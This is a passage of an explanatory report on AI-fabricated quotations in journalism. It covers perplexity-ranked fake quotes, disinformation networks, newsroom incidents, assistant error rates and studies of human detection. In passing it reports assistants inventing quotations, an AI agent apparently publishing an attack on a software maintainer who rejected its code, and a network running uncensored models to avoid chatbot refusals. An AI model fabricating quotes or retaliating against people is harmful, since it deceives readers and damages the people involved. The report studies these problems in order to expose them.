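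Counting the names would therefore favour people in the article and people so well known that a model expects them anyway. Leaving the names out of the count would weaken this effect but not end it, because the name still comes before the statement and affects the probability of every word in it. Models have also trained on far more quotations from presidents than from harbour masters. Familiar speakers may rank first simply because they are familiar, though Huang and McKeown did not test this. A low score also doesn't mean that a statement is typical of its speaker. If Tennick were famously rude but a model had no text about her, a polite statement would probably still have the lowest score.

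There is no evidence that the quotation with the lowest perplexity is the most persuasive. Huang and McKeown tested detectors with and without the invented authorities, but they did not compare their rule with any other, such as choosing at random or asking people to choose. Their plausibility ratings were for whole articles. The program also varied the wording after the ranking, so the sentence with the lowest perplexity did not always go into the article.

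### The most probable text is often dull

Choosing the most expected candidate has another drawback, which researchers had documented before PropaNews. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared GPT-2's continuations of web passages with the human-written ones. The human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, produced text with a perplexity of 1.48, and about 29% of its passages ended in a repeating loop, compared with fewer than 0.3% of the human passages. Sampling from all possible tokens produced text with a perplexity of 22.73 that often made no sense.

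Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so their writing keeps returning to less probable but more informative words. The conjecture fits the breakwater example, where "cracked" is improbable because it adds information the article had not already given.

Their remedy, nucleus sampling, discards the least likely tokens at each step and picks at random from the rest. It produced text with a perplexity of 13.13, close to that of human text. Huang and McKeown used nucleus sampling when they trained BART to write false sentences. If they also used it for the quotations, which the paper doesn't specify, choosing the candidate with the lowest perplexity afterwards undid part of the benefit.

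In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 passages that GPT-2 had given very different probabilities. Ratings rose with probability until the log probability of the passage reached about −58, then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap. The passages in their main experiment were 30 tokens long, and at that length the turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.9. Passages more probable than this often just repeated the prompt.

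Only about 0.5% of the texts GPT-2 generated were past that point, so a person who takes the first text will seldom fall into the trap. The risk is higher for someone who picks the most probable of many texts. If each of 200 candidates independently had a 0.5% chance of being past the turning point, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one was, and a rule that keeps the candidate with the lowest perplexity would then select such a text. The real figure for BART's quotations could be quite different, because they are shorter and have to fit between two existing sentences. But the PropaNews statement about the air strike near Brega, which told readers almost nothing new, looks like a mild case of the trap.

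### Perplexity as a fact-checking signal

Other researchers have used low perplexity for nearly the opposite purpose, as a sign that a claim is well supported. In *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) placed trusted evidence before a claim, used a language model to measure the perplexity of the claim's tokens alone, and labelled the claim as supported if the result was below a threshold. They needed at most 50 labelled examples to set the threshold. Some true and false claims differ in perplexity even without evidence. With GPT-2, the claim that washing hands prevents the spread of diseases scored about 97, while the claim that it helps the spread scored 201.

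The method can partly distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones. With the largest version of GPT-2, it correctly classified 73.7% of claims from FEVER, a collection of statements based on Wikipedia, half of which were supported. Without the evidence, accuracy fell to 56.7%, close to chance. For scientific claims about COVID-19, however, accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 73.4%. GPT-2 predates the pandemic, so its scores probably reflected in part how strange the myths sounded.

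Lee and colleagues' method is compatible with using perplexity to choose a fake quote, because in both cases a low score means that the text agrees with what comes before it. Lee and colleagues put reliable evidence before the text they score. In PropaNews, the preceding text includes the false sentence, so a statement can get a low score by agreeing with that sentence.

Even with good evidence, the method handles small but important words such as "not" poorly. When Lee and colleagues added a negated version of every COVID-19 claim, such as "does not help" for "helps", accuracy fell from 66.8% to 53.0% in the test with two labelled examples. Accuracy that low would be close to useless for checking a quotation about whether a minister will resign.

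They also propose a more modest use, in which human fact-checkers start with the claims that have the highest perplexity. In both of their COVID-19 collections, more than 80% of the top-ranked claims were unsupported. This was a clear improvement on a random order for the scientific claims, 59% of which were unsupported overall, but only a small one for the PolitiFact claims, where the figure was 77%. Checking quotations in this order could backfire, because an editor would leave until last the least surprising ones, which a generator like PropaNews is designed to select.

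A year earlier, *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2020) had tested a version that briefly trained GPT-2 on the evidence. This version classified 74.4% of the PolitiFact claims correctly, slightly worse than labelling every claim false. One error was a true claim in a sarcastic style, whose odd sentence structure gave it an extremely high perplexity. Spoken remarks often have odd structures too, so a verbatim quotation could easily get a higher perplexity than an invented one.

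The team also excluded the speaker's own statements from the evidence. That makes sense for checking whether a claim is true, since people shouldn't be able to vouch for themselves, but checking whether a quotation is genuine requires the speaker's own words.

### Model judges and other rankers

Since PropaNews, researchers have increasingly used a second language model, known as a judge, to choose among candidates. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) describes a set-up in which one model writes several answers and the judge either compares them in pairs or scores each from 1 to 5. Researchers can tell a judge what to look for, such as whether an answer addresses the question, which they can't do with perplexity.

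In Choi and Li's comparison, using a judge to choose from 16 answers worked less well on code and mathematics than picking the one with the lowest perplexity. This was true for both models. A reward model, a program trained specifically to score answers, did best on mathematics, with 82% for Qwen and 63% for Llama. ModeX, Choi and Li's own method, picks the answer that shares the most wording with the others. It roughly matched perplexity on mathematics and did better on some other measures.

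*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) is more favourable to judges. Answers chosen by a judge scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer when the judge had 4 options, and 17.2 points higher when it had 40. But the final grader was also a language model, so some of the gain may come from biases shared by the two models. A judge can also perform well on average but choose poorly between close candidates. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the top mark, the choice is random and the expected quality is only 0.74.

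A language model used as a judge may also bring back the preference for familiar text. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had language models judge the same pairs of chatbot responses that people had compared in 33,000 conversations. Most of the models they could test favoured the lower-perplexity response more strongly than people did, whether or not the model had written it. Familiarity probably explains only part of judges' preference for their own answers, because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this preference remained when only low-perplexity texts were compared.

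None of these studies ranked invented quotations, so whether a judge would choose more convincing ones than perplexity does is an open question.

### When a quotation sounds exactly right

A forger today can make the same kind of selection without a ranking program, by asking a chatbot for several statements and keeping the most convincing one. Quotations fabricated by accident sound plausible without any selection. An editor therefore can't tell whether a quotation is real by how well it suits the story.

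An editor can learn little from whether a quotation sounds right. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 95 out of 100 selected fakes sound right for their stories, and that 80 out of 100 genuine quotations do. Finding that a quotation sounds right then multiplies the odds that it is fake by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which is slight evidence against it. On the same figures, an awkward quotation would be more likely to be genuine than it was before the editor read it, but that would be a poor reason to print it, since a forger can choose an awkward statement just as easily.

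## How invented quotes reach the news, and how often

Invented quotations reach readers in three main ways. Some people publish them on purpose, for advertising money or political influence. Some reporters copy them from an AI tool, thinking they are real. AI assistants such as ChatGPT also give them directly to people who ask about the news. The evidence about forgers and newsrooms consists of individual cases that somebody caught, but journalists have also measured an error rate for assistants.

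### Quarrels that never happened

In September 2026, a Facebook page called Mood Space described a series of clashes involving well-known Australians, none of which took place. In *Foreign-run page spreads political disinformation*, Elmas checked three of the posts for AAP FactCheck, part of the Australian Associated Press (AAP) news agency.

One post described a heated television debate between Murray Watt, the environment minister, and Peta Credlin, a TV presenter, and attributed a made-up insult to her. Another claimed that Andrew Hastie, a Liberal MP, had warned that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese faced 30 years in jail over the return of Australians from Syria. It included the fabricated quotation "Lock them up or send them home!" The third claimed that Peter Dutton, a former opposition leader, had called Albanese a string of rude names in a speech accepting a leadership award. AAP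 found no credible reports of the debate, the warning or the award.

Hastie is the only official among the three people quoted. His invented quote is also the most plausible, because he really had criticised the government's handling of the returns.

According to Meta, which owns Facebook, users based in Vietnam run Mood Space. They probably do it for money. A comment under the post about Credlin and Watt linked to an expanded version of the story on a website crowded with advertisements.

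Two weeks later, Elmas's *Foreign disinformation network targets Australians with fake breaking news* described a second page run from Vietnam, 365 Daily News. The page had started posting about Australian politics in August and also sent readers to a site full of advertisements. On 26 September it claimed that Albanese had called Credlin an "insult to Australian values" and that Credlin had rebuked him on her programme. AAP found no credible record of Albanese saying this and rated the quotation fabricated.

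At least 12 other pages published nearly the same post. Some had names that suited a news outlet, such as Australia Times and Daily Observer, while others were called Future Cinema, Gaming Video and Mood Space. Facebook users in Indonesia also often copy such posts to earn money from the traffic. AAP dates some of the Indonesian copies of the Albanese post to April, five months before 365 Daily News published it. If that date is right, 365 Daily News was reusing a quote that had already been invented.

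The same page also made up a parliamentary hearing. It claimed that One Nation leader Pauline Hanson had questioned Foreign Minister Penny Wong's department at Senate Estimates, where senators examine public spending, about A$82 million in government funding. The official transcripts list no Estimates hearings in September.

AAP established that AI made the picture of Credlin and Watt. Their complexions looked unnatural, and Google's Gemini assistant detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that marks images made with Google's AI tools. AAP also showed that the quotations are fabricated, but it did not establish whether a person or a language model wrote them.

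A model could easily have written the quotes, but a person can think up "Lock them up or send them home!" in a few seconds, and the network produced so many posts partly by copying the same one from page to page. Language models are more useful for the long articles on the linked websites, which would take a person some time to write.

Neither fact-check mentions a correction by the people running the pages. In October, AAP reported that the operation was still creating new ones.

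### State-linked operations

Governments and their contractors have more to gain from a made-up statement by a minister than a clickbait page does. The best-known state-linked operation that uses language models to write news is CopyCop, a Russian network named by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*, CopyCop was publishing more than 19,000 articles a month in 2024. It used AI to copy, translate and edit reports from mainstream media, and some of its sites imitated established outlets such as the BBC.

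CopyCop has since grown to more than 300 fake media sites, according to Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*. Recorded Future (2025) also identified two uncensored versions of a small Llama model from Meta that the network probably runs on its own computers. If so, commercial chatbots' refusals to write fake news don't affect CopyCop.

These figures count articles and websites, not invented quotations. A model that rewrites thousands of news reports a month will almost certainly alter some quotations, including some from officials, though this is an inference from how models handle summaries. To document a case, an investigator would need the published sentence, evidence that a model wrote it, and evidence that the official never said it. Getting all three is hard because an operator who runs a private model leaves no records with an AI company.

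The quality of such material may also limit its use. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a study of CopyCop and several other influence operations, describes their AI output as often poor but easy to produce in bulk. If an operation invents a statement by a foreign minister, the ministry can deny it, which is not a risk with a slanted rewrite of a real report.

Some operations use real people's names to gain credibility without inventing any quotes. In 2026, OpenAI described a fake research institute linked to a Russian influence campaign, whose website listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled, 34 had been copied from elsewhere online, some under the wrong author's name. An article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor by Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford, appeared under the name of a professor at Nottingham. These cases involved academics,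 but the same method would work with a minister's speech. A misattributed speech would also be harder to expose than an invented one, because a search for the words would find a real text.

### The governor of Wyoming

In 2024, the *Cody Enterprise*, a Wyoming newspaper, published invented quotations from the state's governor. A reporter at a rival paper found them. Hanson (2024) reported the case for the Associated Press in *Reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake stories and quotes*.

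CJ Baker of the *Powell Tribune* regularly read the *Enterprise*, a competitor, and noticed that some quotations in stories by its new reporter, Aaron Pelczar, seemed slightly off. A story about a poaching case quoted a wildlife official and a prosecutor in the style of a press release, but there was none, and their agencies didn't know where the words had come from. Pelczar's story about a shooting in Yellowstone National Park included a moral about the unpredictability of human nature, which reminded Baker of a chatbot. An article about a parade ended by explaining the inverted pyramid, the standard structure of a news story.

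Two of the stories that Baker questioned quoted Governor Mark Gordon, whose staff learned of the quotations only when Baker called. Gordon's spokesperson said one quotation, about a workplace safety rule, was "entirely fabricated". For the other, Pelczar appeared to have joined an invented passage to a genuine one from a press release about the new director of the state's Game and Fish Department. This kind of quotation is particularly deceptive because a reader who searches for the genuine half will find it on an official website and may not check the rest.

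Baker met Pelczar and his editor, Chris Bacon. According to Baker, Pelczar admitted using AI but said he had never intentionally tried to misquote anybody. Pelczar resigned. The *Enterprise* then began reviewing everything he had written in his two months there, and by mid-August it had found AI-generated quotations attributed to six people in seven stories. Seven people told Baker that Pelczar had quoted them without speaking to them. The paper's count may be lower because its review was still going on.

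Some of the people Bacon contacted told him the quotations sounded like things they would say. Bacon apologised in an editorial and took the blame for not catching the fabrications. In a separate editorial, the publisher, Megan Barton, called AI a new form of plagiarism, although the main offence here was making up quotations. The *Enterprise* had no AI policy when Pelczar joined, partly because Bacon thought it obvious that reporters shouldn't have AI write their stories. He promised to have one within days.

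Inexperience does not explain every case. Pelczar was new to journalism, and his small paper had given him no rules about AI, but the *New York Times* reporter who misquoted Pierre Poilievre was not new to the job and worked at a paper that had such rules.

### The leader of Canada's opposition

On 14 April 2026, the *Times* published an article by its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, about Prime Minister Mark Carney's Liberals securing a majority in Canada's parliament. The fullest account is Cyca's (2026) *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, in the Canadian magazine *The Walrus*.

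Several Canadian Conservatives had left their party to join the Liberals. The *New York Times* falsely quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, as saying in a March speech that if these "turncoats" had "any shred of integrity left", they should resign that night and run in a by-election the next day. The quotation also appeared in print, on page A7, according to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

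The next day, a reader named Iris replied on Bluesky, a social network, to Stevis-Gridneff's post about the article. Iris had looked through Poilievre's March speeches without finding the remark, and asked where it came from. The *Times* corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days later. A spokesperson told Cyca that the correction was delayed because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly.

The *Times* replaced the quotation with one from a speech in April, in which Poilievre gave his "personal opinion" that voters should be able to petition to throw out a member who switches parties. This is milder than the invented quotation, which told the defectors to resign at once, and it is a different proposal because it would give their constituents a new power.

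According to the spokesperson, the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like quotations transcribed from it. The reporter could have checked the quotations by watching the video. A tool that provides a real link beside an invented transcript may be more dangerous than one that gives no source, because the link makes the transcript look verified.

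The *Times* said in the editors' note, which Willison reproduces, that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. Beyond such checks, its AI policy already required journalists to begin any use of generative AI with facts they had vetted, and editors to review the results. The spokesperson would not tell Cyca which tool the reporter had used, or whether reporters may publish AI-generated text if they check it first.

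On 12 May, the *Times* reminded its freelance contributors not to submit anything that AI tools had generated or modified. *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, described the timing as odd because a bureau chief, not a freelancer, had written the Carney article. The *Times* said the message was unrelated to recent events.

Cyca argues that newspapers punish freelancers for misusing AI but excuse their own senior staff. She compares the staff cases with that of Alex Preston, a freelance critic who admitted using AI for parts of a book review in the *Times* after it emerged that the tool had plagiarised a *Guardian* review. The *Times* reportedly said that he would not write for it again. Copying another critic's work is a different offence from misquoting a politician, so the two cases don't prove a double standard. But the comparison does show that penalties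 are far from settled. Before AI, a reporter who published made-up quotations could expect to lose the job, because everyone would have assumed the reporter had invented them. An editor now has to decide how much to blame a reporter who didn't check an AI tool's output and unknowingly published false quotations.

### Other newsrooms in 2026

The *Times* error was one of several that year with a similar cause, though most of the people misquoted were not officials.

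In February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used piece of software. An AI agent had apparently published an attack on him after he rejected its code. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the Ars Technica article attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that weren't in it, and that he said on the blog that he had never written or said them.

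Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, said that he had been ill and in a hurry, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog instead of the original. Ars Technica took the whole article down the same day. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) called the quotations a serious failure of the site's standards and said that a review of recent work had found no other cases. The site also apologised to Shambaugh.

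A month later, the European newspaper group Mediahuis suspended Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and former head of the group's Irish division. His job by then included exploring the responsible use of AI in newsrooms. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, had found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of the 53 posts in Vandermeersch's online newsletter. One of the people Vandermeersch misquoted wrote CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). One post about a CJR project had invented quotations from eight commentators, academics and journalists, none of whom appeared in the part of the project that the post covered.

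Vandermeersch said that he had summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries and quoted people as saying words that he should have presented as paraphrase. The CJR writer rejected this explanation because she could find no record of having said anything similar that could have been paraphrased. Removing the quotation marks would have been an adequate correction only if the tool had reworded something she had said, rather than inventing the opinion.

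A case at the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* in May did involve a public body, Denmark's economic council, which advises the government. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) ("Berlingske employee returns to work after invented quotations") covers it. In an article about the council's report on drinking water, *Berlingske* quoted the council as stating that water treatment would have to become very cheap before it was preferable to a ban. The council had written almost exactly this, but with a reservation that both of its estimates were uncertain. The printed version left out the reservation, which altered the quotation and made it sound more certain than the original.

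The same article quoted three professors. A journalist at *Information*, a competing newspaper, could not find two of them. The third name belonged to a real researcher, but he worked at a different university and had never spoken to *Berlingske*. *Berlingske* corrected the article, sent its author home and hired an outside consultant to examine everything else the author had written since January. The consultant found small errors in four other articles, none connected with AI, and the author returned to work in June.

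Review by the original reporters doesn't always catch mistakes. CJR describes a tool that the American publisher McClatchy uses to turn its journalists' finished stories into versions for other audiences. In April, a version published by the *Sacramento Bee* mixed up the accounts of different women who had accused a politician of harming them. The reporters who wrote the original story had reviewed this version and missed the mistake. The paper removed the sentence without publishing a correction. McClatchy said an editor had thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made the statement.

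People outside the newsroom noticed the invented quotations: a rival reporter in the *Enterprise* case, a reader in the *Times* case, and a journalist from another paper in the *Berlingske* case. A freelancer exposed Vandermeersch, and Shambaugh publicly disputed his own misquotation. In these accounts, no editor at the publication stopped the quotation before it appeared. Editors may catch many others that nobody hears about, but the published cases depended on an outsider who knew the subject, became suspicious and took the trouble to search. A dull quotation from a deputy minister in a small country would attract much less scrutiny.

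Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of such incidents, *AI journalism mistakes*, for the trade magazine *Press Gazette*. The list is useful for finding cases, but it can't show how often invented quotes reach the news. It contains only incidents that have come to light, and it also includes columns by authors who don't exist and articles written with undisclosed AI help.

### How often assistants get quotations wrong

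When an assistant answers a reader directly, there is no reporter or editor to catch an invented quotation. The best figures are still those from the EBU and BBC evaluation of October 2025, which found a 12% rate of significant quotation problems. The table breaks that rate down by assistant and covers 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 news questions. Journalists assessed the answers, checking whether the quoted words matched the cited source and whether the assistant had named the right speaker.

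| Assistant | Answers assessed | Answers with direct quotations | Significant quotation problems | Lesser quotation problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 262 | 28 (11%) | 65 (25%) |
| Copilot | 675 | 190 | 8 (4%) | 43 (23%) |
| Gemini | 675 | 290 | 59 (20%) | 103 (36%) |
| Perplexity | 681 | 311 | 33 (11%) | 80 (26%) |
| All four | 2,709 | 1,053 | 128 (12%) | 291 (28%) |

The percentages are shares of the answers that contained quotations. About one in 21 of all answers had a significant quotation problem. The assistants differed more on this measure, because Copilot quoted less often as well as more accurately. About one Gemini answer in 11 had such a problem, compared with one Copilot answer in 84.

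Gemini's true rate may be higher still. The journalists marked "don't know" for 10% of its answers with quotations, compared with no more than 4% for any other assistant. A likely reason is that Gemini's sources were often missing or wrong, which made its quotations harder to check. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of all its answers.

The 12% figure is a rate per answer, not per quotation. Suppose 100 answers contain three quotations each, and 12 of the answers have a problem. If one quotation is wrong in each of those 12, the rate per quotation is 12 out of 300, or 4%, and if all three are wrong, it is 12%. It could be above 12% if the faulty answers contained more quotations than the others. The EBU and BBC did not publish the number of quotations, so readers cannot calculate the rate per quotation from the rate per answer.

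The 12% figure covers quotations from anyone, not only officials. For example, when asked whether Viktor Orbán, then prime minister of Hungary, was a dictator, Gemini put quotation marks around a description of him as Putin's bridgehead in the EU. The phrase, which was about an official rather than from one, was not in the source Gemini gave and appears to be fabricated. The figure excludes the Perplexity answer about Birmingham's refuse strike because the BBC had added that question to the shared set.

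In 87 of the 128 answers with significant problems, the assistant cited the evaluating broadcaster as the source of at least one faulty quotation. This is partly because every question included a request to use that broadcaster's material where possible. Even so, a reader would often have seen a false quotation with a trusted broadcaster's name attached.

The test was in some ways easier for the assistants than ordinary use. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their websites, but they lifted the blocks while they collected the answers. The broadcasters chose questions on which they had published plenty of material, and did not try to provoke mistakes. Because they had to settle the questions well in advance, they left out most breaking news, which assistants are known to handle badly. The error rate in ordinary use at the time may well have been higher.

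These figures are now old, however. The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, using the free versions of the assistants. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models have since replaced both. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% between December 2024 and mid-2025. But the BBC had used paid or business versions of some assistants in the earlier round, so the products had changed as well as the models. The published comparison also has no separate figures for quotations.

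A later round would show whether quotations have improved, but none seems to have appeared. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. When the EBU called for stricter rules on AI-generated news at a United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026, coverage still relied on the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). One obstacle is the time the work takes, since some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer.

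The share of people who use AI assistants for news rose from about 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's annual surveys. Even if the error rate has fallen by a quarter since the study, this growth could have kept the number of people who see a false quotation about the same.

More recent testing by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, gives some idea of how current chatbots perform. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and analysed the responses to 22 of those questions. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods on the most sensitive civic topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current and were inconsistent about naming their sources. Full Fact scored them on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.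 A misquotation could lower the factuality score, but Full Fact did not score quotations separately, so there is no figure to compare with the 12%.

Assistants have also become less likely to decline to answer. The EBU and BBC cite tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which assistants gave no answer to 31% of questions in August 2024 but answered every question a year later. NewsGuard links this to a rise in false answers.

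### The missing figure

Nobody has measured what share of the official quotations in published news are invented. The EBU and BBC rate can't be used to estimate that share, because it describes assistants' output before any reporter has checked it, and most reporters don't get their quotations from assistants.

The newsroom reviews come closer to showing how often this happens, since each examined one writer's whole output over a period. Vandermeersch had false quotations in 28% of his posts. The consultant at *Berlingske* found no further AI errors in nearly five months of work by the writer of the drinking water article. These results are too far apart for an average to mean much, and both reviews took place only because someone had already caught the writer.

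A proper estimate would require a large random sample of published quotations from officials, with each one traced to a recording, a transcript or the official's office. If one quotation in 1,000 were invented, a researcher who checked 1,000 would have a 37% chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, the researcher would have to check about 3,000 and find every one genuine. Many quotations would also be hard to check because they come from telephone calls that nobody recorded. The researcher could ask the official, who may not remember the remark or may prefer to disown it if it turned out badly.

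## Whether readers can tell an invented quote from a real one

People who have only the text of a political statement do little better than chance at judging whether the politician made it. Readers and rival reporters exposed the false quotations in *The New York Times* and the *Cody Enterprise* by looking for the words elsewhere. Researchers have mostly studied how readers judge a statement before they do any such checking, when they have only the statement and the speaker's name.

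### Two presidents in print and on video

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, tested people on 32 short speeches, each lasting about 20 seconds. Half were real excerpts from speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. For the other half, the researchers picked statements from pundits and fact-checking sites that resembled the way one of the presidents talked. Voice actors read these scripts, and software altered real footage to match the president's lips to the words. (A video of this kind is called a deepfake.)

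Participants saw each speech in only one format, such as a transcript or a full video, and judged whether it was fabricated. The table shows how often they were right in three of the experiments. Guessing would score 50%.

| Format | Recruited Americans, 2021 (501 people) | Website visitors, 2021–22 (41,313 people) | Recruited Americans, 2023 (1,006 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% | 58% |
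| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 85–86% | 82–83% | 74% |

Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how a politician says something than on what the politician says. The voice, the pauses and the movements of the mouth helped participants more than the words did, and readers of a transcript or a printed quotation have only the words.

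The website visitors scored 43% on transcripts, which is worse than chance. If they judged equal numbers of real and invented speeches, they accepted the invented ones as real about 14 percentage points more often than the real ones. About three-quarters of them lived outside the United States, so many may not have known the presidents' views or habits of speech well. The recruited participants are a better guide to American readers, but they accepted real transcripts only about 14 percentage points more often than invented ones.

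Sound was already less helpful for spotting fakes by 2023. That year, Groh and colleagues compared actors' voices with synthetic ones in videos that used the same false scripts. Participants recognised 83% of the fakes with actors' voices but 72% of those with synthetic voices. The synthetic voices probably explain part of the fall in the audio scores between 2021 and 2023, although the 2023 participants also had a harder task because nobody told them how many speeches were fake or whether their answers were right.

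The preprint of Groh and colleagues' paper gives the 2023 results for each speech. Most readers accepted eight of the 16 invented transcripts as real, and most rejected three of the 16 real ones. Averaged over the speeches, about 62% of readers accepted a real transcript and 48% accepted an invented one.

Judgements this weak are of little use to an editor. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the quotations an editor receives are invented, and that the editor is as good a judge as these readers. A quotation the editor judges to be real would still have about an 8% chance of being invented, and one the editor judges to be fake would have only about a 13% chance.

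### When nobody mentions fakes

The participants in those experiments knew that some of the speeches might be fake. Newspaper readers are seldom so alert to fakes. In December 2023, Groh and colleagues gave 200 people ten speeches each and asked only what came to mind. Three of the researchers then marked the replies that expressed suspicion.

Participants were suspicious of 7.3% of the invented transcripts and 4.8% of the real ones. For videos with sound, the figures were 32.4% and 6%. Ordinary readers would probably notice fewer invented transcripts, because these participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each speech and write something about it.

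### A language model on *Question Time*

People wrote the false scripts in those experiments, but Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, studied statements written by a language model. They collected 520 answers that 112 public figures, about half of them politicians, gave on the BBC debate programme *Question Time* in 2020 and 2021. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, used a short biography of each speaker to write its own answer to each question in the speaker's name. A representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers, believing that everything they read came from the programme.

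Raters who saw one answer at a time judged the model's versions more authentic (more likely to be the speaker's own) than the real ones. The difference was 0.66 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium effect. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen imitation would outscore a randomly chosen real answer about 68% of the time. When raters saw both answers side by side, the difference shrank to 0.22 standard deviations but still favoured the model.

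The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans, because raters read transcripts of their live television answers, while the model produced tidy prose. Raters also found the model's answers much more coherent and relevant. A quotation in a news report is usually the speaker's neatest sentence or comes from a press release, so real quotations would probably do better against imitations than these transcripts did.

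Herbold and colleagues also attributed some of the real answers to other public figures, chosen at random, to check whether raters would believe anything that looked like a debate answer. Raters found these answers 0.46 standard deviations less authentic than the same answers under the right names, so they were paying some attention to whether the words suited the speaker.

That sensitivity would help less against misattributions by AI assistants. ChatGPT credited Yulia Svyrydenko's praise of the minerals deal to Volodymyr Zelensky, the president she served under. Ministers and their leaders tend to defend the same policies, so a reader would have little reason to doubt the attribution.

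The imitations didn't have to match the speaker's real opinion to seem authentic. Raters judged about half of them to differ in content from the real answer and only about a third to be similar, and they found the similar ones no more authentic than the others. Raters apparently wanted an answer that a person with that background might give, which is much easier for a model to produce than the person's real answer.

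Software could measure differences between the model's style and the speakers'. The real speakers used phrases such as "I think" far more often, while the model used a more varied vocabulary and repeated more words from the question. Raters didn't judge the imitations less favorably because of these differences. They were no less confident about the imitations than about the real answers, so their confidence didn't indicate whether they were right.

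### Why people doubt a statement

*How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025) examines what makes people suspicious. In July 2022, the University of Amsterdam researchers showed Americans deepfake videos of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives. In one video she called for Democrats and Republicans to come closer together, which resembled things she had really said. In the others she attacked her own party or expressed sympathy for Republicans. The researchers asked the 601 participants for their thoughts without mentioning fakes, then sorted the replies.

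| | Plausible message | Implausible message |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the video as authentic | 69.6% | 38.5% |
| Doubted it | 7.4% | 18.7% |
| Were sure it was fake | 3.7% | 20.5% |

The remaining replies did not address the question, for example because they only insulted Pelosi.

The researchers made all the videos from the same footage with the same technique, so technical flaws can't easily explain these differences. Yet among the reasons for doubt, signs of manipulation came up more often for the implausible messages (41.8%) than for the plausible one (15.6%). People seem to look for flaws in the picture mainly after they become suspicious of the words. A mismatch with Pelosi's known views was the most common reason for doubting the implausible messages (47.1%), but accounted for only 5.8% of the doubts about the plausible one.

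Many viewers of the plausible video resolved their doubts by concluding that Pelosi had said the words but didn't mean them. Some suggested that she was reading a script or speaking under pressure. This makes invented quotations harder to detect, because a reader who already thinks politicians are insincere can explain away a slightly odd quotation without wondering whether it is real.

An earlier Dutch experiment by the same team, *They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes* (2024), included text as well as video. The 829 participants received either a politician's real speech or a version with a radical right-wing populist message added. They struggled to tell the deepfake from the real video, and those who had doubts more often objected to the content than to technical glitches.

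This suggests that people judge a printed quotation largely by whether it fits what they know of the speaker's views and manner. Language models are good at producing text that fits. When the official is obscure, readers have even less to compare the quotation with and can only judge whether it sounds like something a minister would say, which models are also good at producing.

### Real statements that sound false

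The same habit can lead readers to reject genuine statements. The clearest example in Groh and colleagues' experiments is a 2012 recording in which an open microphone picked up Barack Obama talking privately to Dmitry Medvedev, then president of Russia. Participants in one of the 2023 experiments watched a selection from 60 videos, 22 of them real, and misjudged this one more often than any other real video. The preprint doesn't explain why. The sound and picture may have contributed, but a private aside also sounds very different from an ordinary presidential speech.

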